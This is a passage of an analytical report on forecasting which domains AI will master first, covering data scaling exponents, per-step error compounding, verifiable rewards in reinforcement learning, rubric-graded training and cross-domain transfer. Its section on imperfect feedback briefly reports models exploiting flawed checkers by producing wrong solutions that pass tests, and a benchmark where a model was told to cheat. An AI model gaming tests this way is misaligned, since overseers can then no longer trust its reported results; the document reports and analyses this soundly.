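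In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data and measured how often the robot succeeded. The average exponent across 131 fits was 0.276, so halving the reducible failure rate takes about 12 times as many demonstrations. They conclude that robotics improves notably faster with scale than language does. This comparison is unfair to language, because their language exponent, 0.076 for data, comes from a formula with no floor for unavoidable loss. Treating that loss as if more data could remove it makes the slope flatter. With a floor, the exponent for text is 0.28 to 0.37, at least as high as for robots. The exponents also measure different things, since the one for language describes loss and the one for robots describes failed tasks.

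The average exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for unseen tasks. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data, and the best success rates averaged 67%, so these results are not good evidence about the 99.9% reliability a household might want.

The required precision can also change the exponent. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a square peg into a square hole. As they added demonstrations, the failure rate fell with an exponent of 0.72 when the clearance was 10 millimetres, but only 0.19 when it was 4 millimetres. The data needed for a given success rate grew ever faster as the clearance approached a limit, about 2.35 millimetres for their system. The limit depended on the equipment, and adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered it.

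| Task | What falls | Exponent | Increase needed to halve it | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss, with data | 0.28 | 12 times | 5–500 billion tokens |
| Text, Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss, with data | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 240 of the same runs |
| Driving video, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* | Reducible loss, with compute | 0.154 | 89 times | 5,500 hours of video |
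| Keeping in lane, Naumann and colleagues | Reducible path error, with data | 0.413 | 5.4 times | 16–8,192 hours |
| Changing lane, Naumann and colleagues | Reducible path error, with data | 0.348 | 7.3 times | 16–8,192 hours |
| Seen robot tasks, Sartor and Thompson | Reducible failure rate, with data | 0.389 | 5.9 times | Typically a tenfold range |
| Unseen robot tasks, Sartor and Thompson | Reducible failure rate, with data | 0.155 | 88 times | Typically a tenfold range |
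| Peg with 10 mm clearance, Xu and colleagues | Failure rate, with data | 0.72 | 2.6 times | Sets such as 200–2,000 demonstrations |
| Peg with 4 mm clearance, Xu and colleagues | Failure rate, with data | 0.19 | 38 times | Sets such as 200–2,000 demonstrations |

Exponents vary more within robotics than they differ between robotics and text. A forecaster therefore can't expect one robotics exponent to hold for inserting both a loose-fitting peg and a tight one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that an exponent depends on how researchers measured it as well as on the kind of model. It also notes that robot recordings tend to resemble one another, so much of a large dataset acts like repeated data.

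The survey lists Generalist AI as pretraining on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation, compared with the 1,000 hours behind Figure's Helix 02. Generalist AI reported that error kept falling as a power law in data, except in small models, which stopped improving. That result comes from a company blog and has not been peer reviewed. If it holds up, at least one firm has a less severe shortage of robot data than Figure's total suggests.

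### From lower loss to finished tasks

Most of these laws predict loss or a similar average error, but people who use AI care whether it finishes the job. Educating Silicon gives the example of a program that learns to write letter by letter. It is trained to get each letter right, but a spell-checker marks whole words. If letter errors are independent and 70% of letters are right, 34% of three-letter words pass but only 3% of ten-letter words. At 90%, the figures are 73% and 35%, and at 99% they are 97% and 90%. As letter accuracy improves steadily, the pass rate for long words stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

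The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and one mistake ruins the result, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, a model needs about a tenth of the error per step. If error per step fell with data at the exponents fitted to text, that reduction would take between 540 and 3,700 times as much data. AI should therefore master domains made of long tasks, where one mistake causes failure, later than we would predict from their data alone.

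Real errors are rarely independent, and many can be fixed. A programmer can run her code, see it fail and correct it. A system that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its own mistakes is left with a tenth as many errors, with no extra training data. In other domains, one error makes the next more likely. A self-driving car that drifts slightly out of its lane has few examples of how to recover, because recordings of careful human drivers seldom include that situation.

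Naumann and colleagues think this partly explains what happened when they put their networks in control of a simulated car. Predictions of the human driver's path kept improving up to 8,192 hours of data, but the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours, at about one kilometre. The test used two highway scenes with little traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that collisions and departures from the road in another simulator levelled off after about 20,000 training scenes for a model that imitated recorded drivers.

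Baniodeh and colleagues found the opposite at Waymo, where failures in simulation kept falling as pretraining compute grew. Their models received the positions of nearby road users instead of raw camera images, and each test lasted only 30 seconds. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the conflicting results. A forecaster shouldn't assume that driving safety will improve as smoothly as loss does.

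Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* is more optimistic. It attributes many sudden jumps in performance to tasks that a model can either do or not do. One such task is predicting the output of the middle-square method, which makes random-looking numbers by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits. A model fails at this until it learns the method, and then it is always right. Epoch AI argues that scientific reasoning and most other valuable work allow partial success, and that average scores over many tasks rise smoothly with scale.

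The average score is less useful for predicting the order of domains, because the order depends on the score in each domain. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in college biology (80% against 71%) but lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%). The lower mathematics score may be due to chance, but Chinchilla's lower loss on general text clearly didn't improve every subject equally.

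### How variety changes the requirement

A more varied domain can need much more data than another with the same tolerable error rate, which is why Educating Silicon considers highway driving easier to learn than city driving. NVIDIA's data show a similar contrast between manoeuvres. After 8,192 hours of training, the network's predicted position three seconds ahead was wrong by an average of 0.88 metres when the car stayed in its lane, 1.54 metres when it changed lane and 1.73 metres when it turned. These differences may also reflect how often each manoeuvre appeared in the recordings, of which 92% showed lane keeping, 5% turns and 3% lane changes.

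Rare situations account for much of the extra data that a varied domain requires. Suppose a car needs 1,000 examples of a situation to handle it well. If the situation occurs every ten miles, the developer needs 10,000 miles of recordings, but if it occurs every 100,000 miles, the developer needs 100 million. Tesla's 250 million miles would contain enough examples of both, but only about 25 of a situation that occurs every ten million miles. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that rare situations help explain why their driving models needed so many examples for their size, and suggest that developers either collect more data or choose their training examples better.

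For robots, Sartor and Thompson cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which performance improved as a power law in the number of different objects and environments, with exponents between 0.45 and 0.84. At those rates, halving the error would take about two to five times as many objects and environments. *Physical AI* notes that in such experiments the benefit of further demonstrations levelled off, so a company that films a thousand more towels in the same laundry room may gain less than one that films a few towels in each of fifty homes.

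## When can a machine produce its own training data?

When a verifier can score attempts automatically, a developer can train a model through reinforcement learning, and computers can keep producing new attempts for as long as the developer pays for them. The developer can then avoid much of the work of collecting recordings, such as filming towels in fifty homes, which takes people, cameras and months. A forecaster who counts only recordings will place such domains too late in the order in which AI will master them.

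### Chess without human games

In 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind trained a program called AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without showing it a single human game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. For each position, a neural network gives a set of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Before each move the program explores 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves the network rates highly. This search produces a better-informed set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides until the rules decide the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

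$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found, and the third keeps the weights, $\theta$, small. A better network improves the next search, which then supplies better examples.

The network started from random weights. For chess, it played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, while 64 newer chips did the training. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. The finished version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Chess programs had been beating human champions since 1997, so beating Stockfish meant playing at a superhuman level. Training took 24 million games and 12 hours for shogi, and 21 million games and 34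 hours for Go.

Compute replaced expert effort as well as data. Stockfish relied on features that programmers and grandmasters had refined over decades, whereas DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules and a few small hints, such as the typical length of a game. But AlphaZero needed far more practice than a human does. Someone who plays ten games a day for fifty years plays about 180,000, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many to learn chess. This was feasible because each game needed only computing. The skill was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

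### Checked answers in mathematics and code

Mathematics problems and programming tasks have no opponent, but a program can often check the result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a language model it had trained on such problems. DeepSeek started from its pretrained V3 model and skipped the human demonstrations that usually begin post-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, simple checkers matched the model's final answers against known ones, ran its code, and confirmed that it had set out its reasoning in the required format.

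For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and training compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

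*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) places this above the average human contestant's score, which is much easier to beat than the best contestants' scores.

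A few hundred problems can yield a lot of training data. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an experiment with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The planned run would go through a set of 618 training tasks 30 times, with eight attempts per task each time, producing about 148,000 checked attempts. The paper lists generating long answers and running the verifier among the most resource-intensive steps.

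### Which tasks a machine can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei made this pattern into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Anyone can confirm a finished sudoku in moments, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that developers can train AI more easily on tasks whose solutions are easier to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

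- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list. A task suits this kind of training if the environment is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Efficiency combines Wei's conditions of speed and scale. Karpathy's new condition is resetting, which is possible for a program that crashes but not for a company that goes bankrupt.

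The table applies both lists to five domains. The entries are rough judgements. The rows on speed and scale cover Karpathy's efficiency condition.

| Condition | Code with tests | Formal proof | Drug trials | Legal argument | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, given a specification | Yes | Mostly | Often disputed | Partly |
| Speed | Usually seconds | Usually seconds | Months or years | Months | Years |
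| Scale | Thousands at once | Thousands at once | Limited by patients | Limited by judges | Very few |
| Low noise | Depends on the tests | Very low noise | Good in large trials | Noisy | Noisy, since luck matters |
| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | No, valid or invalid | Size of the effect | Weak | Profit |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Only with new patients | Rarely | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Only after the trial | No | Only after years |

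Code and formal proof meet nearly every condition, so they come early on both lists. Drug trials and companies have measurable outcomes, such as survival and profit, but they fall short because results take so long and nobody can treat the same patient again from the start or rerun the same year of trading.

A single rating for a domain can hide large differences between its tasks. A program can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not whether a judge will find the argument persuasive. A laboratory can test a molecule on cells long before anyone knows whether it helps patients. AI should therefore master parts of these domains well before the whole. Developers can make a task easier to check if they can pay experts in the domain to write an answer key or a set of tests.

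Even a perfect verifier checks only what someone has specified. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the formal statement, but the statement may not express what the mathematician meant.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weak because, as he also notes, virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, which leaves almost no hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and a defender can call any stubborn problem unsolvable. A comparative claim is more useful for forecasting. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his views, Karpathy thinks AI will eventually be able to automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the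 order.

### The price of a success

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. With $m$ checks running at once, each taking time $t$, the average wait is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{t}{pm}$$

as long as $m$ is smaller than $1/p$. The wait can't fall below $t$, because even an immediate success takes one check to confirm.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If each attempt takes a ten-second software test to check, one computer can check 1,000 attempts in 2.8 hours, for less than three dollars at a dollar an hour. If each attempt takes a two-week laboratory trial, checking 1,000 of them on one bench takes 38 years and, at $1,000 a trial, costs a million dollars.

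A laboratory with 1,000 benches could run all the trials at once and finish in two weeks, but it would still be slower over a full training run. The batches must run in sequence because the model has to learn from one before its next attempts can improve. The Dafny experiment processed 16 tasks at a time, which implies about 1,160 batches over 30 passes.

| | Ten-second software test | Two-week laboratory trial |
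|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts, one at a time | 2.8 hours | 38 years |
| 1,000 attempts, all at once | 10 seconds | 2 weeks |
| 1,160 batches in sequence | 3.2 hours | 44 years |

These times leave out the computing that produces each attempt. More benches can't shorten the 44 years in the last row, so a laboratory has to learn from fewer, larger batches or use existing data to pick better candidates to test.

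Existing data matters even more when the success rate is close to zero. At one success in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Every answer in such a group scores the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the AIME. At that rate on every training problem, about 74% of groups of eight would have contained at least one correct answer. Its starting rate was that high because pretraining had already taught it a good deal of mathematics.

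Small gains in skill can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to complete a task. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 93% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,400 attempts. At 96% per step, it succeeds about once in 60. Recorded demonstrations that raise accuracy by those three percentage points would cut the attempts needed for each success by more than 95%. Demonstrations can therefore be most valuable when a model is almost skilled enough for practice to be feasible.

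AlphaZero didn't need pretraining, because two players who move at random still produce a winner in some games, and the opponent improves along with the learner. But a program that writes random symbols has almost no chance of producing a valid proof. A developer who didn't pretrain the program would have to start with much easier problems or find a way to give partial credit.

### Wrong, unrealistic and slow feedback

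*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a model can exploit an imperfect checker, for instance by finding incorrect solutions that still pass a set of software tests. Such errors do the most damage where the model is weakest. Suppose the checker passes 1% of bad attempts. If only one attempt in a thousand is good, about ten bad attempts pass for each good one, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. If half the attempts are good, only about 1% of those that pass are bad.

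A check can also be accurate but incomplete. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports. Its original rewards covered correctness and format, but not clarity. DeepSeek had to add supervised examples and other rewards to make R1 more useful.

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that problems of this kind will keep AI from mastering most domains inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Code is one of the easiest domains to check, so tests of political or business skill will probably miss even more problems.

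Better checkers are a partial answer, but they take care to build. Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a programming test, with METR, which measures what AI systems can do. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases from the model and scores the result on a separate system without the original program. When the developers explicitly told a model to cheat, it failed to do so. But rebuilding a program is an unusually favourable case, because the original supplies the right answer to every test.

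AlphaZero's simulator was perfect because the rules of chess fully determine the result of every move. A robot's simulator only approximates friction, soft cloth and worn joints, so a controller can learn a movement that works in the simulation but fails in a kitchen. Developers can vary the simulated conditions or correct them with real measurements, but someone has to collect those measurements.

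Reed argues that markets are even harder to simulate, because nobody knows what customers will want until they choose. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. The rules are known, but his careful plans fail within minutes because he can't predict the other players. In a two-player contest such as chess, a strong strategy works against any opponent, so a model can learn well by playing against itself. In a negotiation among several parties, a good move depends on what the others want, and a model that practises against copies of itself may learn their habits.

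Reed argues that the ability to learn from far fewer examples won't help future AI if the relevant examples don't exist. He also doubts that researchers could develop a good method for learning on the job without varied real problems to test it on. His argument is persuasive about systems cut off from the world, but companies already use AI to work with customers, and Reed himself expects this to supply the missing data, slowly and expensively. His argument therefore predicts a longer delay in domains where results take longer to come back. An advertisement gets its first clicks within minutes, while a drug for a chronic disease may need years of trials.

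### Rubrics and model judges

Many questions have no single correct answer, but some answers are still clearly better than others. InstructGPT's reward model learned to score answers from human rankings. In a newer method, another language model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a checklist written for that question.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method in medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field. A strong language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria per question, guided by a reference answer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, to write answers that a judge, GPT-4o mini, would score highly. In one version the reward for an answer was

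$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential points had a weight of 1.0, avoiding a common error 0.9, important points 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that made the essential point and avoided the error, but did nothing else, would score 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A second version worked better: the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10.

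On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by doctors, this second version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. A further comparison used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
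|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model did much better when it practiced with a rubric than when it imitated experts. Expert knowledge still mattered, because the model wrote better rubrics when it had a reference answer. With one, its rubrics worked about as well as those written by people, which suggests that experts could supply answers and leave much of the rubric-writing to a machine.

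The scores need some caution because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge likes. This is less of a problem for the science questions, which have fixed answers, and the gain on those was much smaller. The researchers also work at Scale AI, which sells training data. A medical rubric measures whether an answer contains what doctors think it should, which is quicker to establish than whether a patient recovers but doesn't measure recovery itself.

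Researchers have since combined exact checks with rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which using exact checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Other work adds rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) moves further from exact checking by having the model verify its own work and give graded rewards. This brings some legal and medical tasks closer to being trainable, but the model can't learn differences in quality that the judge can't recognise.

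### Long software tasks with cheap tests

Comparing tasks within software isolates the effect of checkability better than comparing code with medicine, because code and medicine also differ in how much data they have. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compares software tasks in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), using 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's standard set of tasks. He had expected a factor of four.

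Greenblatt's evidence includes two large software projects that he thinks would take a person between 3 and 30 years. Working almost alone, AI systems completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He spent one or two hours writing instructions and had to nudge the systems to keep going. The code was poor, and the systems often chose badly what to do next. On an AI research task that needed better ideas, they made only a few days to just over a week of progress. Greenblatt didn't disclose what the two projects were, so others can't check his estimates for them.

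Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and the finished system can keep testing and correcting its own work. A task can have the first advantage without the second. The blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a developer can train a model on contest problems with an answer key, but the model has no key when a user brings it a new problem. Greenblatt thinks checking during the work matters more, because the gap between tasks with both advantages and tasks checkable only in training looks much larger to him than the gap between that second group and tasks that are hard to check at all. A forecaster should therefore ask both whether developers can check the work in training and whether the model can check it during use.

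A reader replying to the post on LessWrong suggested another explanation, that many of these projects break into small pieces, so a large team could finish them by fixing one failed test after another, with each person working for only a few days. On that view, the real horizon may be days or a week, and the systems succeed mainly because the work divides easily. Greenblatt replied that a horizon that short was reasonably likely under that definition, but that AI with such a horizon could still have large practical effects. If the objection is right, AI will be slower to master checkable tasks that someone has to understand as a whole.

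MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI models rebuild existing programs, provides more public evidence. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The new version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Models may have seen the original programs in pretraining, although they also rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) cites an estimate of about 30% for the best models of a year earlier.

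## Can training in one domain replace data from another?

A general-purpose model uses the same weights for French, chemistry and Python, and what it learns from one subject can improve its performance in another. Researchers call this transfer. If transfer is strong enough, AI could master a domain early with hardly any data from it, and a forecaster who ranked domains only by their own data would place that domain much too late in the order.

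### What pretraining is worth in domain data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer from ordinary text to Python, a programming language. They trained some networks on Python alone, and others on text first and then on Python. For each pretrained network, they worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python was scarce, it followed

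$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python in the second stage of training, in characters, and $N$ is the number of weights. The exponents are not those of the Chinchilla law. For text to Python, the fitted values were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the network had. The ratio in the paper's chart is nearer 1,000, so the formula is only accurate to about a factor of two here.

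The benefit shrinks as data from the domain accumulates. With 3 million characters of Python, the ratio falls from 475 to about 72. With more than 100 million characters, networks with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, as if pretraining had set their weights too firmly to adapt.

Transfer increases with model size, and a model with ten times the weights gains 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of GPT-3 that has trained on only one character of Python, pretraining on text provides as much benefit as 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative because it extrapolates to a model about 100 times larger and a dataset about 100,000 times smaller than those they tested.

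Pretraining also helps more when its data is similar to the target data. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. For the 40-million-weight network, pretraining is then worth about 545 million characters, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone.

The formula leaves out the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't show whether enough general text could replace domain data altogether. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed this with another formula:

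$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the amount of data from the new domain. As $p$ grows, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ approaches zero, but $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains. Only data from the new domain can reduce the loss that $G$ causes.

He took 15 versions of a model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each further on small samples from five sources. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. With $f = 1{,}000$, near the top of the range he tested, unlimited pretraining would still leave a reducible loss of 0.11 for the mathematics papers and 1.10 for the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's loss is higher, as expected, since pretraining on general text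 can't teach a model facts about invented people.

A cat's genome gave a gap of only 0.55, although it looks nothing like text. Barnett thinks this is because the genome contains little structure that a model could learn at all, so a small gap doesn't prove that a domain is easy. He suggests measuring gaps to estimate how hard different tasks will be to automate, but considers it too early for firm conclusions. The measurements take little compute. His whole study used less than a millionth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B.

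### Exchange rates between languages

Languages make a good test of transfer because the task stays much the same while the amount of text varies enormously. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments using text in more than 400 languages. Leaving aside their correction for repeated text, they count a model's effective data in a target language as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i$$

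where $D_t$ is text in the target language, $D_i$ is text in another language and $\tau_i$ is an exchange rate. If $\tau_i$ is 0.1, ten tokens of Spanish are worth one of Catalan. Giving the most common companion languages their own rates, instead of one rate for all other languages, raised the share of variation the formula explained in new language mixtures from 66% to 82%. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the same kind of exchange rate to convert one type of medical scan into another. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a measure of total transfer explained at least 98.5% of the variation in loss for English, French, German and Korean.

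Data from one domain is often a poor substitute for data from another. Longpre and his co-authors compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on a single language. They scored each pair, with zero meaning that the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a typical second language slowed learning. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Whether one language helped another also didn't predict whether the second helped the first.

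Part of the trouble is that languages compete for a limited number of weights. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the same loss in each by using 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. That saving is useful but far smaller than the 475-fold gain in the Python example, where the network had very little data from the target domain.

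They also found that adapting a multilingual model worked better than training from scratch until the data reached 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, a model trained on that language alone did better. Few domains have that much data, so most should still gain from general pretraining.

These laws predict loss, which is an imperfect guide to performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases.

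### Translating languages with little text

Translation offers more direct evidence about tasks. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended machine translation to over 200 languages, partly through transfer between languages. The project also paid for human translations in 43 languages and mined the web for hundreds of millions of matching sentences.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's later system raises the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400. It produces better-than-trivial translations from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. The gap was even wider in existing general-purpose models. In a test translating Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages, many models that could understand a rare language produced text that didn't even remotely resemble it.

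A likely explanation is that a reader can guess at an unfamiliar language from related words and context, while a writer has to know its words and grammar. Transfer therefore helps more with understanding a language than with producing it, so a forecaster should predict a separate date for each. Meta's team also needed new data, including purpose-made sentences in 108 languages with extremely little text. With the right data, their specialised models, which had 1 billion to 8 billion weights, matched or beat a general model with 70 billion on this task.

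Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that translation quality drops steeply for rarer languages. They had models translate English passages through a series of other languages and back, then scored how well the meaning survived. A score above 80 usually counts as a faithful translation. Leading open models scored above 88 on series of widely used languages and below 50 on series of languages with little text.

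*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports the opposite for medical texts. Four leading models preserved meaning as well in languages with little text as in languages with a lot, although their wording in languages with little text was further from that of professional translators. The two studies used different models, languages and kinds of text, and errors can build up over a chain of translations. The medical result also relies on automatic scores. Together, the studies suggest that transfer can be enough for some less-used languages but fails for others.

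Models can also learn from material in the prompt, such as a description of a language's grammar. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning to make better use of such material. The model then translated languages absent from that training far better than a model trained on example translations. Its results were still worse than those for languages with more text, and no human judges checked the translations.

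### Heart traces and robots

Outside text, transfer depends on the pretraining method as well as the data. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained over 120 networks on 2.3 million heart recordings. Some networks learned to predict six diagnostic labels, while others learned patterns in the recordings without labels. On clinical tasks that pretraining hadn't covered, progress in label-free pretraining transferred up to 7.6 times as efficiently as progress in labelled pretraining, measured by the exponent that relates pretraining loss to loss on the new task. A forecaster who counts only labelled recordings would therefore miss much of a medical dataset's value.

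Household robots have the most to gain from transfer, because they have so little data. Many developers now start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and train it further to output movements. Such a network can already recognise a mug and interpret a request to put it by the sink, so the robot data mainly has to teach the movements. But pictures and text contain little information about force, so transfer should help more with choosing an action than with carrying it out.

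Figure's comparison of networks with and without pretraining suggests that training on human movements helps robots. But Figure pretrained on its own recordings of people at work, so the test doesn't show how much web pages and photographs would have helped. Sartor and Thompson found that extra demonstrations helped much less on tasks outside the training set than on tasks within it, which is a reason for caution about transfer.

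### Do all abilities rise together?

If one general ability governed performance in every domain, models that scored higher on one test would also score higher on others. Statisticians could then summarise most of the differences between models with a single number, called a common factor. This pattern would make each domain's own data look less important.

Multilingual tests show part of this pattern. Skorobogat and colleagues compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. The ranking of these six versions on a translated mathematics contest correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on a similar contest in English, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between a test of regional knowledge and an English knowledge test was 0.83. One model's mistakes on the mathematics questions in French, Russian and Thai were all in reasoning, not comprehension. Models also did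 most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. Mathematical skill learned largely in English evidently carries over to other languages.

Yet the mathematics ranking had almost no correlation (−0.09) with users' ratings of the same models across seven languages, while success at round-trip translation correlated with those ratings at 0.94. Writing well in a language seems to be partly separate from mathematical ability. These figures are rough because they come from only six related models.

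Even a strong common factor would be weak evidence of transfer. If a company buys better data for every subject, all its scores will rise together, even if no subject helps another. A common factor also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a model performs better in one domain than in another. A model could rank first at both essay writing and folding towels even if it wrote excellent essays and failed to fold most towels.

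### Does every skill need its own experts?

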